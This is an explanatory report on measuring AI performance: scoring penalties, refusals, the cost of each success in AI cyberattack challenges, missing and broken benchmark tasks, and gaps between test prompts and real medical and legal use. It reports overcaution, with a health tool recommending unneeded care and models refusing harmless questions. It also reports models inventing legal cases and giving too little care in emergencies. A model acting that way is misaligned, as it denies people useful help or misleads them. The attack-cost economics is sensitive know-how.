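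The penalty should reflect how much harm a mistake does in deployment. If a wrong refund costs the office three times what a correct one saves, m should be 3. Some multiple-choice tests with four options deduct one-third of a point for a wrong answer, so a blind guess earns nothing on average. With that penalty, a model that is only 30% sure still raises its expected score by answering.

Accuracy per answer has the opposite weakness, because a model can score 100% by answering only the question it is surest of and declining the other 99. Evaluators who report this metric also need to report the share of questions answered. Two models are easiest to compare when they answer a similar share.

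Even rare refusals can matter when the measure requires consistency. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because they consider their questions harmless and see no good reason for a model to decline them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its runs, but counting those refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%, because a single refusal can make a whole family of questions count as failed. In a test made up of dangerous requests, a refusal would count as a success.

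### Cost per success

For some decisions, the number of attempts matters less than what they cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure called expected cost per success:

expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, gives two examples from its challenges. In one, a model had to exploit an incorrectly used cryptographic scheme. It succeeded on 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, so each success cost about $224. In the other, the model had to move through a network and exploit a known vulnerability. It succeeded on 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, so each success cost about $965.

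Many criminals can afford $224, so even a 1.7% success rate can make an attack worthwhile. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a challenge as practically solved. The argument is strongest for an attacker who can try many targets, loses little when an attempt fails and needs only an occasional success. It is much weaker for a spy attacking one well-defended system, who needs a high chance of success within the first few tries because a failed attempt might alert the defenders and permanently close off the route.

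The average also understates the budget an attacker needs to be confident of success. At 1.7% per run, an attacker who spends the expected $224 makes about 59 attempts and still has a 36% chance of no success. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 175 attempts and $670. Both probabilities assume that runs are independent and that the model can sometimes succeed against this target.

Low success rates are also hard to measure precisely. Suppose an evaluator sees one success in 24 runs at $40 each. The estimated cost per success is $960, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.1% to 21%, so the true cost could be from about $190 to $38,000. That range is too wide to tell whether a small criminal group could afford the attack.

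If no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero. The amount spent is then the most informative number, and Irregular contrasts a task still unsolved after $10,000 with one the evaluators abandoned after $2. Even 100 straight failures at $1 a run are still compatible with a success rate of just under 3%, or about $34 per success.

Businesses can also use cost per success, but they have to include the cost of checking which attempts worked. Suppose one model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while another costs $4 and succeeds 80% of the time. Both cost $5 per success. If an employee must check every attempt at $10 each, the first model costs $55 per success ($11/0.2) and the second costs $17.50 ($14/0.8). Cheap attempts with a low success rate make sense only when checking is also cheap, as it is for an attacker who can see immediately whether a break-in worked.

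Prices also change. Irregular notes that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests repeating tests regularly or publishing the number of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) alongside the price. A real attack could cost more than the measured amount because the test environments differ from live systems with active defences, or less if the attacker has better tools.

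The denominator can also be money itself, with each task counted by its price. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a professional's on 240 paid freelance projects. The main measure is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good, but Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also defines "dollars earned", the total price of the projects that the agent completes to that standard.

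The share of projects completed and the share of value completed can differ a lot because a few large projects make up much of the value. The projects are worth $143,991 in total, and half of them cost $200 or less. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would score 50% by project but at most 17% by value. A freelancer wondering how many commissions are at risk would want the share of projects, while a company estimating possible savings would want the share of value.

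### Tasks that nobody ran

The Remote Labor Index also shows what can happen when an evaluation stops early. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed 16.1% of projects to a professional standard. Evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The percentage corresponds to 35 successes:

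- 35/218 = 16.1% if the 22 missing projects are left out
- 35/240 = 14.6% if they all count as failures
- 57/240 = 23.8% if they all count as successes

Leaving out the missing projects is reasonable if they resemble the rest. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, had found them evenly spread across fields and levels of difficulty. That makes 16.1% a fair estimate of the full result. If the agent had run out of time on the hardest projects, the estimate would have been too high, because the missing projects would have been mostly failures.

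Counting every missing task as a failure helps check a ranking. Fable 5 was ahead even on this assumption, since the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 8.3%. If Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 15%, the missing projects could have decided the order.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives Fable 5's score as 15.8%, but Human Progress quotes an earlier version of the text that gave 16.1%. Since 38 successes in 240 projects would give 15.8%, one possible explanation is that the evaluators later covered the missing 22 projects and the agent succeeded on three of them. That would be a 14% success rate, close to its rate on the others.

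Newer models have exceeded all of these scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% on the index. With successes this common, missing tasks could matter more to the result in one respect, because assuming that they all failed would be less accurate.

### Tasks that are broken

An evaluator may also have to drop faulty tasks. In the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, models change existing software, and hidden tests check the result. The leading pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that found roughly 30% of those tasks were broken.

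The audit's automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The remaining 445 tasks didn't get the same scrutiny, so some of them may be broken too.

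OpenAI sorts the problems into four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** require details of the code that the prompt never mentions, so working solutions fail.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably work out.
- **Misleading prompts** point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.

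Low-coverage tests inflate scores, while the other flaws mostly lower them. Removing broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and an auditor removes ten that it failed because the tests were too strict, its score rises to 60/90, or 67%. If the auditor instead removes ten that it passed only because the tests were too lax, its score falls to 50/90, or 56%.

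On SWE-Bench Pro, a pass rate of 80.3% means 587 passes and 144 failures. Removing the 200 tasks that the pipeline identified as broken would leave 531. The model's score on those could be anywhere from 73%, if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if all its failures were on broken tasks. The score would stay at 80.3% only if the model had the same pass rate on broken and sound tasks.

The model failed only 144 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. The pipeline classified about 30 tasks as broken because of low-coverage tests. That leaves at least 26 that the model passed despite a flaw that should have made good solutions fail. Its solutions may have happened to meet the missing requirement, or the original solutions may have been in its training data. OpenAI had already found such contamination in an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In either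 case, some of the passes on broken tasks are doubtful evidence of coding ability.

Auditors may also find some flaws more easily than others. An overly strict test produces failures that auditors can investigate, while passes from a lax test look normal. The engineers chose low-coverage tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the pipeline did so for 4.1%. An audit that concentrates on failures will tend to remove more failures than passes, which by itself raises scores.

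Removing broken tasks also changes the mix of tasks in the benchmark. If most of the broken tasks involve large, complicated features, a larger share of the remaining tasks will be small fixes, and the benchmark will become easier. Repairing the prompt or the tests avoids this, but it takes more work than deleting the task. Whether they remove or repair tasks, evaluators should apply the same rule to every model and ideally settle it before they see how the scores would change.

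OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro. Buyers who have already seen its scores would learn more from a model's result on the tasks that passed the audit than from the original percentage. A large difference between two models might remain without the broken tasks, but a lead of a few points could easily come from them.

### What a report needs to state

Readers can't recover the counts from a percentage, but they can work out any of these percentages from the counts. A report on a benchmark result should therefore include:

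- the number of tasks planned, run and removed, with the reasons for any difference
- the number of attempts at each task, and whether success means one pass, the average or a pass every time
- the number of right answers, wrong answers, refusals, and attempts that crashed or hit a limit, and how each affects the score
- the model's settings and spending limit, and the total cost including failed attempts

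Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the strict measure at its highest reasoning effort and 35.3% at its lowest. Spending limits can also differ between models in the same table. On the Remote Labor Index, the limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 costs more per token. If every project had reached its limit, each success would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough for most projects to finish below them, so the actual costs were probably lower, and Fable 5 could have cost less per success than Opus 4.8.

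Even the number of tasks can be unclear. Scale Labs says the Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, ten of them public, and that all leaderboard scores use the other 230. But the leaderboard scores of 8.33% for Opus 4.8 and 6.25% for GPT-5.5 match 20 and 15 successes out of 240, and no whole number of successes out of 230 gives either figure. The discrepancy makes little difference to the scores, and reporting the raw counts would resolve it. For Fable 5's original result, the report could have included this line: "240 projects planned, 218 evaluated, 35 accepted, 183 rejected, 22 not run because access to the model ended."

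## How do clean test prompts differ from what people ask?

Suppose the customer-service office tests a model on a dispute about a double charge. The test prompt gives the order number, both payment dates, the refund policy and the question to decide. A real customer might write only "you charged me AGAIN". The right outcome is the same in both cases, but with the customer's message the model has to find out the rest itself.

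Requests from real users differ from clean test prompts in several ways:

| Difference | Example | Likely effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | The customer gives no order number | Lowers it if the model guesses, but does little harm if the model asks or looks it up |
| Facts the user doesn't know are relevant | The customer changed bank cards last week and doesn't mention it | Lowers it unless the model asks the right question |
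| Vague goal | "Sort this out" | Lowers it if only one result is acceptable, but can raise it if several would do |
| Several turns | The order number arrives in the third message | Lowers it if the model commits to an early guess, but can raise it if the customer corrects mistakes |
| Errors and loose wording | "chargd twise" | Often small if the facts are all there |
| Irrelevant or misleading detail | "My brother says it's just a pending payment" | Lowers it if the model gives the remark too much weight |

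Most real requests combine several of these. Controlled experiments that change one at a time give a better idea of which ones matter.

### Missing facts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations, normally gives the model the full context of each task in the prompt. In one experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work worse than with the full prompts and found that it struggled to work out the missing context.

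The experiment removed three kinds of help at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It also tested only one model, on an earlier version of the task set. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because a new employee given the same short instructions might also choose the wrong format.

It is debatable how unrealistic the full prompts are. The graders rated 89% of GDPval tasks as well-specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and only 8% as underspecified. But they were reading finished instructions, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that figuring out what the task is often takes effort in real work.

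Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, measured how missing facts affect triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, and wrote 30 cases in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as laboratory results, pulse and blood pressure. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

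In cases with a single correct level, accuracy was 54.6% without the extra findings and 77.9% with them. Most people at home have no laboratory results to type in, so the lower figure is probably closer to accuracy in ordinary use.

Much of the improvement came from minor complaints. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 95.3% of the nonurgent cases without the findings and 34.4% with them. The findings didn't help with emergencies, where it recommended too little care in 56.2% of responses with them and 46.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In some of these responses, it described near-normal values as reassuring. Missing facts made the tool overcautious, which wastes appointments but is less dangerous than missing an emergency.

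### Facts that users don't know are relevant

It is harder for a model to ask for a fact that neither it nor the user has thought of than for an obviously missing detail, such as an order number. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases for *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that open with short, vague and sometimes misspelled messages. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection. Together with the other symptoms, this suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

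In July 2026, the researchers gave these cases to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about long-term illness or regular medication.

A general instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice reduced the 9 cases to 0, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. The instruction improved the timing of the models' questions more reliably than it got them to ask the right ones.

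Hua and colleagues chose the cases to demonstrate the problem and ran each once per model and condition, so the results can't show how common it is. Early advice isn't always harmful. When patients announced a risky plan, such as going to sleep despite their symptoms, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 cases without any special instruction. They were also more careful when the opening message sounded alarming, so the greatest risk may come from serious problems that sound minor. All three models, for example, replied to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions.

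A benchmark prompt that mentions diabetes at the start would test whether the model recognises the danger, but not whether it would have found out about the diabetes.

### Wording and irrelevant detail

Informal wording seems to matter much less than missing facts. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the 60 case versions from the ChatGPT Health study as a patient might, without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then answered either with a letter for the level of urgency or in ordinary prose.

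| | Answer includes a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The models were slightly more accurate with the patient's wording when they answered with a letter, but slightly less accurate when they wrote prose. If informal language confused the models, it should have lowered accuracy in both cases.

The format of the answer had a much larger effect on the four emergency case versions. With the patient's wording, the models recommended too little care in 21% of letter answers and 50% of prose answers. The graders had to reduce each prose answer to a single level of care, and they graded all the too-low ones as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood test at home gave a high reading.

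Part of the apparent penalty for natural prompts can therefore come from the marking. But the models answered each format separately, so their advice may also have changed. Across all cases, about 60% of the prose answers made their advice depend on information the model didn't have. In a real conversation the patient could have replied, but the test ended after one message.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that clinically irrelevant changes in a patient's text also alter triage recommendations, even from strong models. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested one misleading detail, a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were acceptable, the remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. But 30 of the 32 shifted recommendations were still acceptable, and the remark had no significant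 effect in clear cases.

### One request over several turns

Models often do worse when facts arrive over several messages, even if users eventually supply all of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One was a school mathematics problem about how long Jay takes to make 60 snowballs. The first message contained only the question of how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight. Later messages gave how many snowballs he needed, how fast he made them and how fast they melted.

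The researchers compared three ways of giving 15 models the same information:

- the original instruction in one message
- all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list
- at most one piece per turn, with another language model playing the user

Giving the models the pieces in a single list shows whether splitting up the instruction damaged it. The models kept an average of 95.1% of their original performance with the list, so the damage was small. They lost an average of 39% of that original performance when the pieces arrived over several turns.

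That 39% is a relative drop, and the size of the drop varied widely between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.4% to 68.1% on writing code, and from 97.8% to 36.3% on turning requests into software commands.

Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to answer too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those answers even after new facts contradicted them. In the snowball problem, a model might assume that none of the snowballs melt and then try to patch its answer instead of starting again.

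Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared the good runs (the 90th percentile of scores) with the bad ones (the 10th percentile). The score on good runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Much of the problem would therefore show up in pass^10, which requires all ten runs to succeed, but not in pass@10, which requires only one.

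GPT-4o averaged 93.0% on four of the tasks with the original instruction in one message, but 59.1% when the same information came over several turns. Restating all the earlier facts at every turn raised the average to 65.3%, and restating everything in a final message raised it to 76.6%. Scores also dropped with only two messages, in a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may do better to collect all the requirements and put them in a new chat.

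Newer models still have this problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on newer models and found that the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks.

It is unclear how well these figures match the losses in real conversations. Laban and colleagues think they are probably underestimates, because the simulated user always eventually supplied every fact and never changed its mind. But many real users put most of the facts in their first message. The simulated user also didn't check the model's answers, but a real one might notice a mistake and point it out.

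Spreading a request over several turns can even improve results. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building websites through conversation, found that GPT-4o did better over several turns than with one combined prompt, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did worse. Working in turns breaks a large job into smaller steps. FronTalk's users also gave detailed instructions for each change, so the model could do something useful straight away, whereas the first message in the snowball problem has no correct answer on its own.

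In long conversations, a model must also retain and apply earlier facts. In one task from *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Grok 4.5 recalled that the user had a cat and identified lilies as toxic to cats, but recommended other toxic flowers. In another, the user revised a price several times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated one.

### A trial with members of the public

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues combined many of these differences, and a person made the final decision. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024, aiming to match the national population. Each participant worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios, imagining they had the symptoms at home.

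Three doctors wrote the scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The scenarios included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to decide what to mention.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses.

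Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that influenced their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
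| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using models were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, so its success rate was at most about 48%.

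Some of the loss happened because users didn't give the models all the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

Small differences in wording sometimes had large effects. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room, but it correctly told the other, who had described the headache as sudden and the worst ever, to go to the emergency room. The New York Times printed parts of both exchanges in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

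Participants also lost correct answers when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

People without medical training may find it hard to tell good medical answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The doctors rated some chatbots clearly higher than others, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. The groups were small, but the result fits what happened in the trial.

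The drop from 95% to 34% may exaggerate how much useful advice people lost. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, which favours long lists, and participants usually named only one or two conditions. The course of action probably matters more to a patient, and the gap there was only about 12 points. But the models alone chose the wrong course of action 44% of the time, so participants who had followed their advice perfectly would often have made the wrong decision.

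Participants were also acting out a written scenario. They could copy details that a real patient might forget, but a real patient can feel the symptoms and has a stronger reason to answer questions carefully. These differences could make the results better or worse than they would be with real patients.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted the results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. The simulated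 users in Laban's study may also be a poor guide to how real people would do.

### Splitting the gap into steps

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial to estimate how much each difference contributed to the drop in naming conditions:

| Conditions | Success rate | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the prompt and the model answers | 95% | |
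| Patients write the prompt, in one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients talk to the model over several turns | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients give the final answer themselves | 34% | 30 points |

The assumptions behind a benchmark can be divided into two types. Task assumptions are about whether the test conversations resemble real ones, such as in who writes the prompts and how many turns there are. Evaluators can check them by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about whether the benchmark measures what happens as a result of the conversation, such as what a patient decides to do. Checking these requires data on people's decisions or health.

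In this example, task assumptions account for 31 points of the gap and outcome assumptions for 30. Raman and colleagues write the general relationship as

performance in deployment − performance on the benchmark = Σ Γₐ

where Γₐ is the change in performance from removing assumption a. Here the changes are −12, −19 and −30, which add up to −61 points.

As with the customer-service office's harder disputes, the size of each share depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the doctors' prompts would have scored 70% when delivered over several turns. If that change came first, the turns would account for 25 points and the patients' wording for only 6. The total for task assumptions would still be 31 points.

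The even split between task and outcome assumptions depends on which is counted first. The models got 64% of cases right in conversation, but patients ended up with the right answer in only 34%, or about 53% of the cases the models got right. If patients had kept correct answers at the same rate when the model had a perfect prompt, accuracy would have fallen from 95% to about 50%. Outcome assumptions would then account for about 45 points of the total drop and task assumptions for only about 16. Raman and colleagues present the shares as a rough guide to what to test first.

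Better prompts alone can't reveal the last part of the gap, whichever order is used. A benchmark with realistic patient messages over several turns would report 64% in this example, because it would stop before the patient decided what to believe. Simulating that decision too didn't reproduce the gap in Bean, where simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, close to the 64% and far from the 34%.

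A developer could still narrow this part of the gap by changing the product, for example by making the model give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. The developer would need to test the change with people to find out whether it worked.

Raman and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Hager and colleagues found that models that do well on medical licensing exams performed up to 15% worse at diagnosis when they worked from real hospital records. This is mainly a failure of task assumptions, since exam questions provide all the relevant information at the start, while doctors usually have to gather it.

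Abaluck and colleagues (2026) studied health workers who used a language model when deciding how to test and treat patients. The workers reconsidered some of their decisions, and the notes written with the model's help got better ratings. But the workers didn't get better at giving tests for conditions such as malaria to the patients who needed them, so it would have been wrong to assume from the ratings that their testing decisions had improved.

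### BenchmarkCards

Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a short document, called a BenchmarkCard, to make such assumptions easier to spot. It records who wrote the tasks, whether each prompt contains all the necessary information, and whether the model gets one message or several. It also states whether the benchmark treats the model's output as the final decision, and what result it measures. A buyer then notes which of these match the intended use.

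For the customer-service office, a card might show that each test prompt is complete and arrives in one message. The office could check how much this matters by running the model on past messages from customers. It would need a trial with its staff to find out whether they would accept the model's proposed settlements, because that is a question about outcomes. Raman and colleagues recommend testing on conversations before running a trial, since conversations are cheaper to collect than data on decisions.

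A few samples are enough to test task assumptions only when the effect is large. An evaluator comparing two separate sets of prompts would need about 100 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 83%, and more than 2,000 in each for a drop from 95% to 93%.

BenchmarkCards are still a proposal, and Raman and colleagues haven't tested whether they lead to better decisions. A buyer can learn from a card that a benchmark assumes complete prompts, but not how much the score would fall with incomplete ones.

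### Do newer models close the gap?

Bean's trial used models from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but didn't know whether people using them would do better.

The evidence on emergencies is mixed. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 52% of emergency responses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that six models did so 17% of the time on the original prompts for the same emergencies. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the 52% also includes variations in the patient's background and circumstances that the six models didn't face. On the four prompts that both studies used, ChatGPT Health made one mistake (25%), but four prompts are too few to show whether it or the six models did better.

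Other recent tests also show both improvements and remaining problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes recommended less care than patients needed. In Hua's July 2026 study, the models still tended to give advice before asking questions.

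None of these tests included members of the public making decisions with a model's help, so they provide little evidence about the 30 points that Raman and colleagues attribute to outcome assumptions. If a newer model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, and people still kept correct answers 53% of the time, 53% of them would name a relevant condition, only slightly more than the control group's rate of up to about 48% without a model.

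People might also keep more of the correct answers from a better model. About two-thirds of the conditions suggested by the 2024 models were wrong, and participants would find it easier to choose well from a list with fewer mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models would test this. Data collection for the original took less than two months, and paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each came to about £2,900.

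## What do time pressure and legal stakes change?

The participants in Bean's medical trial weren't ill, so a wrong choice did them no harm. A lawyer with a filing due at midnight or a clinician with a full waiting room may check less of what a model gives them. Some mistakes in their work do much more harm than others, and one person usually has to answer for the result. A test with no deadline and no consequences doesn't measure these effects.

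Most benchmarks also count every error equally. Suppose one legal research tool gets 4% of citations wrong, always by giving the wrong page number, while a rival gets 1% wrong, always by inventing a case. The rival scores higher, 99% to 96%. But if a wrong page number costs $20 to fix and an invented case costs $5,000, errors cost an average of $0.80 per citation with the first tool and $50 with the rival.

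### When checking pays

It is worth checking an output when

chance of an error × loss from the error > cost of checking

If an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $100, so a $10 check is worthwhile. If a deadline raises the cost of checking to $150, because the lawyer would have to put off other urgent work, the lawyer skips the check even though an error would still cost $5,000. A benchmark can estimate the chance of an error, but the size of the loss and the cost of checking depend on the user's situation.

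The rule assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only some, the expected loss must be multiplied by the share it catches. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) shows how even a careful check can fail. In June 2023, a New York judge sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first high-profile case of this kind, and attached one of their invented cases to the order. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal research databases, imported the text of the invented case, with links to other invented cases. They removed it within days, but a lawyer searching for it before then might have found it.

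A better model can also lead people to check less. If checks catch 95% of errors, a 2% error rate leaves 0.1% of citations wrong in the finished filing. If a new model's error rate is only 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $5, which is less than the $10 cost of a check. A lawyer who then stops checking saves time, but 0.1% of the citations in the filing are still wrong.

The size of the loss is hard to know in advance. The penalty in *Mata* was $5,000. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 158 US cases involving lawyers and invented material in which the court set a sum of money. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. The checking rule depends on the average loss, which a few very large sums can raise far above the median.

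False citations can lead to losses other than fines. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge ended a case as punishment for false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. If an error would lead to a $39,000 loss, a 2% chance of error would justify spending up to $780 on a check, so even the hurried lawyer should make it.

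The lawyer's own loss can also be smaller than the total loss from an error. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone notices an invented case, the lawyer's expected loss in the first example falls to $50, but an unnoticed error may still harm the client or the other side. Courts and bar associations are trying to close this gap by making the signer responsible. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed requiring signers to vouch for their citations, quotations and holdings.

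Sharing the work also doesn't reduce each person's responsibility. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer received a brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility for its false citations. The judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had broken professional rules but fined only the other two.

### From one citation to a whole filing

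Courts receive whole filings, so the chance of at least one error in a filing is often more useful than the error rate per citation. The calculation is the same as for pass@k, with citations in place of attempts and errors in place of successes. If errors are independent and 2% of citations contain one, a filing with 20 citations has a 33% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰).

| Error rate per citation | 5 citations | 20 citations | 50 citations |
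|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the risk for a 20-citation filing below 5%, the error rate per citation would have to be about 0.26% or lower.

Errors probably aren't independent, because a lawyer who doesn't check one citation may not check any. At an error rate of 2% per citation, 100 filings with 20 citations each contain an average of 40 errors. Those errors could be spread across 40 filings or confined to two filings where every citation is wrong, so the same rate per citation could mean that anywhere from 2% to 40% of filings contain an error.

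If the court imposes one $5,000 penalty regardless of how many citations are wrong, the value of checking each citation depends on how many others the lawyer checks. Checking only one of the 20 is worth about $68, because there is a 32% chance that an error in the other 19 will bring the penalty anyway. Once the lawyer has verified 19, checking the last one is worth the full $100. Checking all 20 reduces the expected loss by about $1,660, which is well above the $200 cost at $10 per check but below the $3,000 cost at $150 per check.

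### Tests of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, the best-known test of specialised legal tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered their plan before running the test. They put the questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. The commercial tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Vendors had advertised this as a way to avoid or even eliminate invented content.

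The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or a false claim that a source supported a statement. By that definition, the three tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools. It answered 42% of questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI.

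Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI had one of the lower hallucination rates, but it gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of questions. It hallucinated on at least 17% of all questions and answered fewer than 40% completely, so more than two in five of its complete answers contained a hallucination. A lawyer who can look elsewhere after an incomplete answer would care more about that rate than about the 17%.

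Magesh and colleagues designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so the results don't estimate how often the tools are wrong in everyday legal work. In a trial run before the main test, one question wrongly assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg hadn't joined the Supreme Court's ruling legalising same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct the mistake and added false information. Practising lawyers may make such mistakes less often, but a hurried lawyer may be less likely to notice when the tool fails to correct one.

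Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) added a human comparison by putting 200 US legal research questions to lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct in substance and contained no incorrect elements, and accuracy made up half of the overall score. Alexi's press release on Business Wire reported 80% accuracy for Alexi and 71% for the lawyers.

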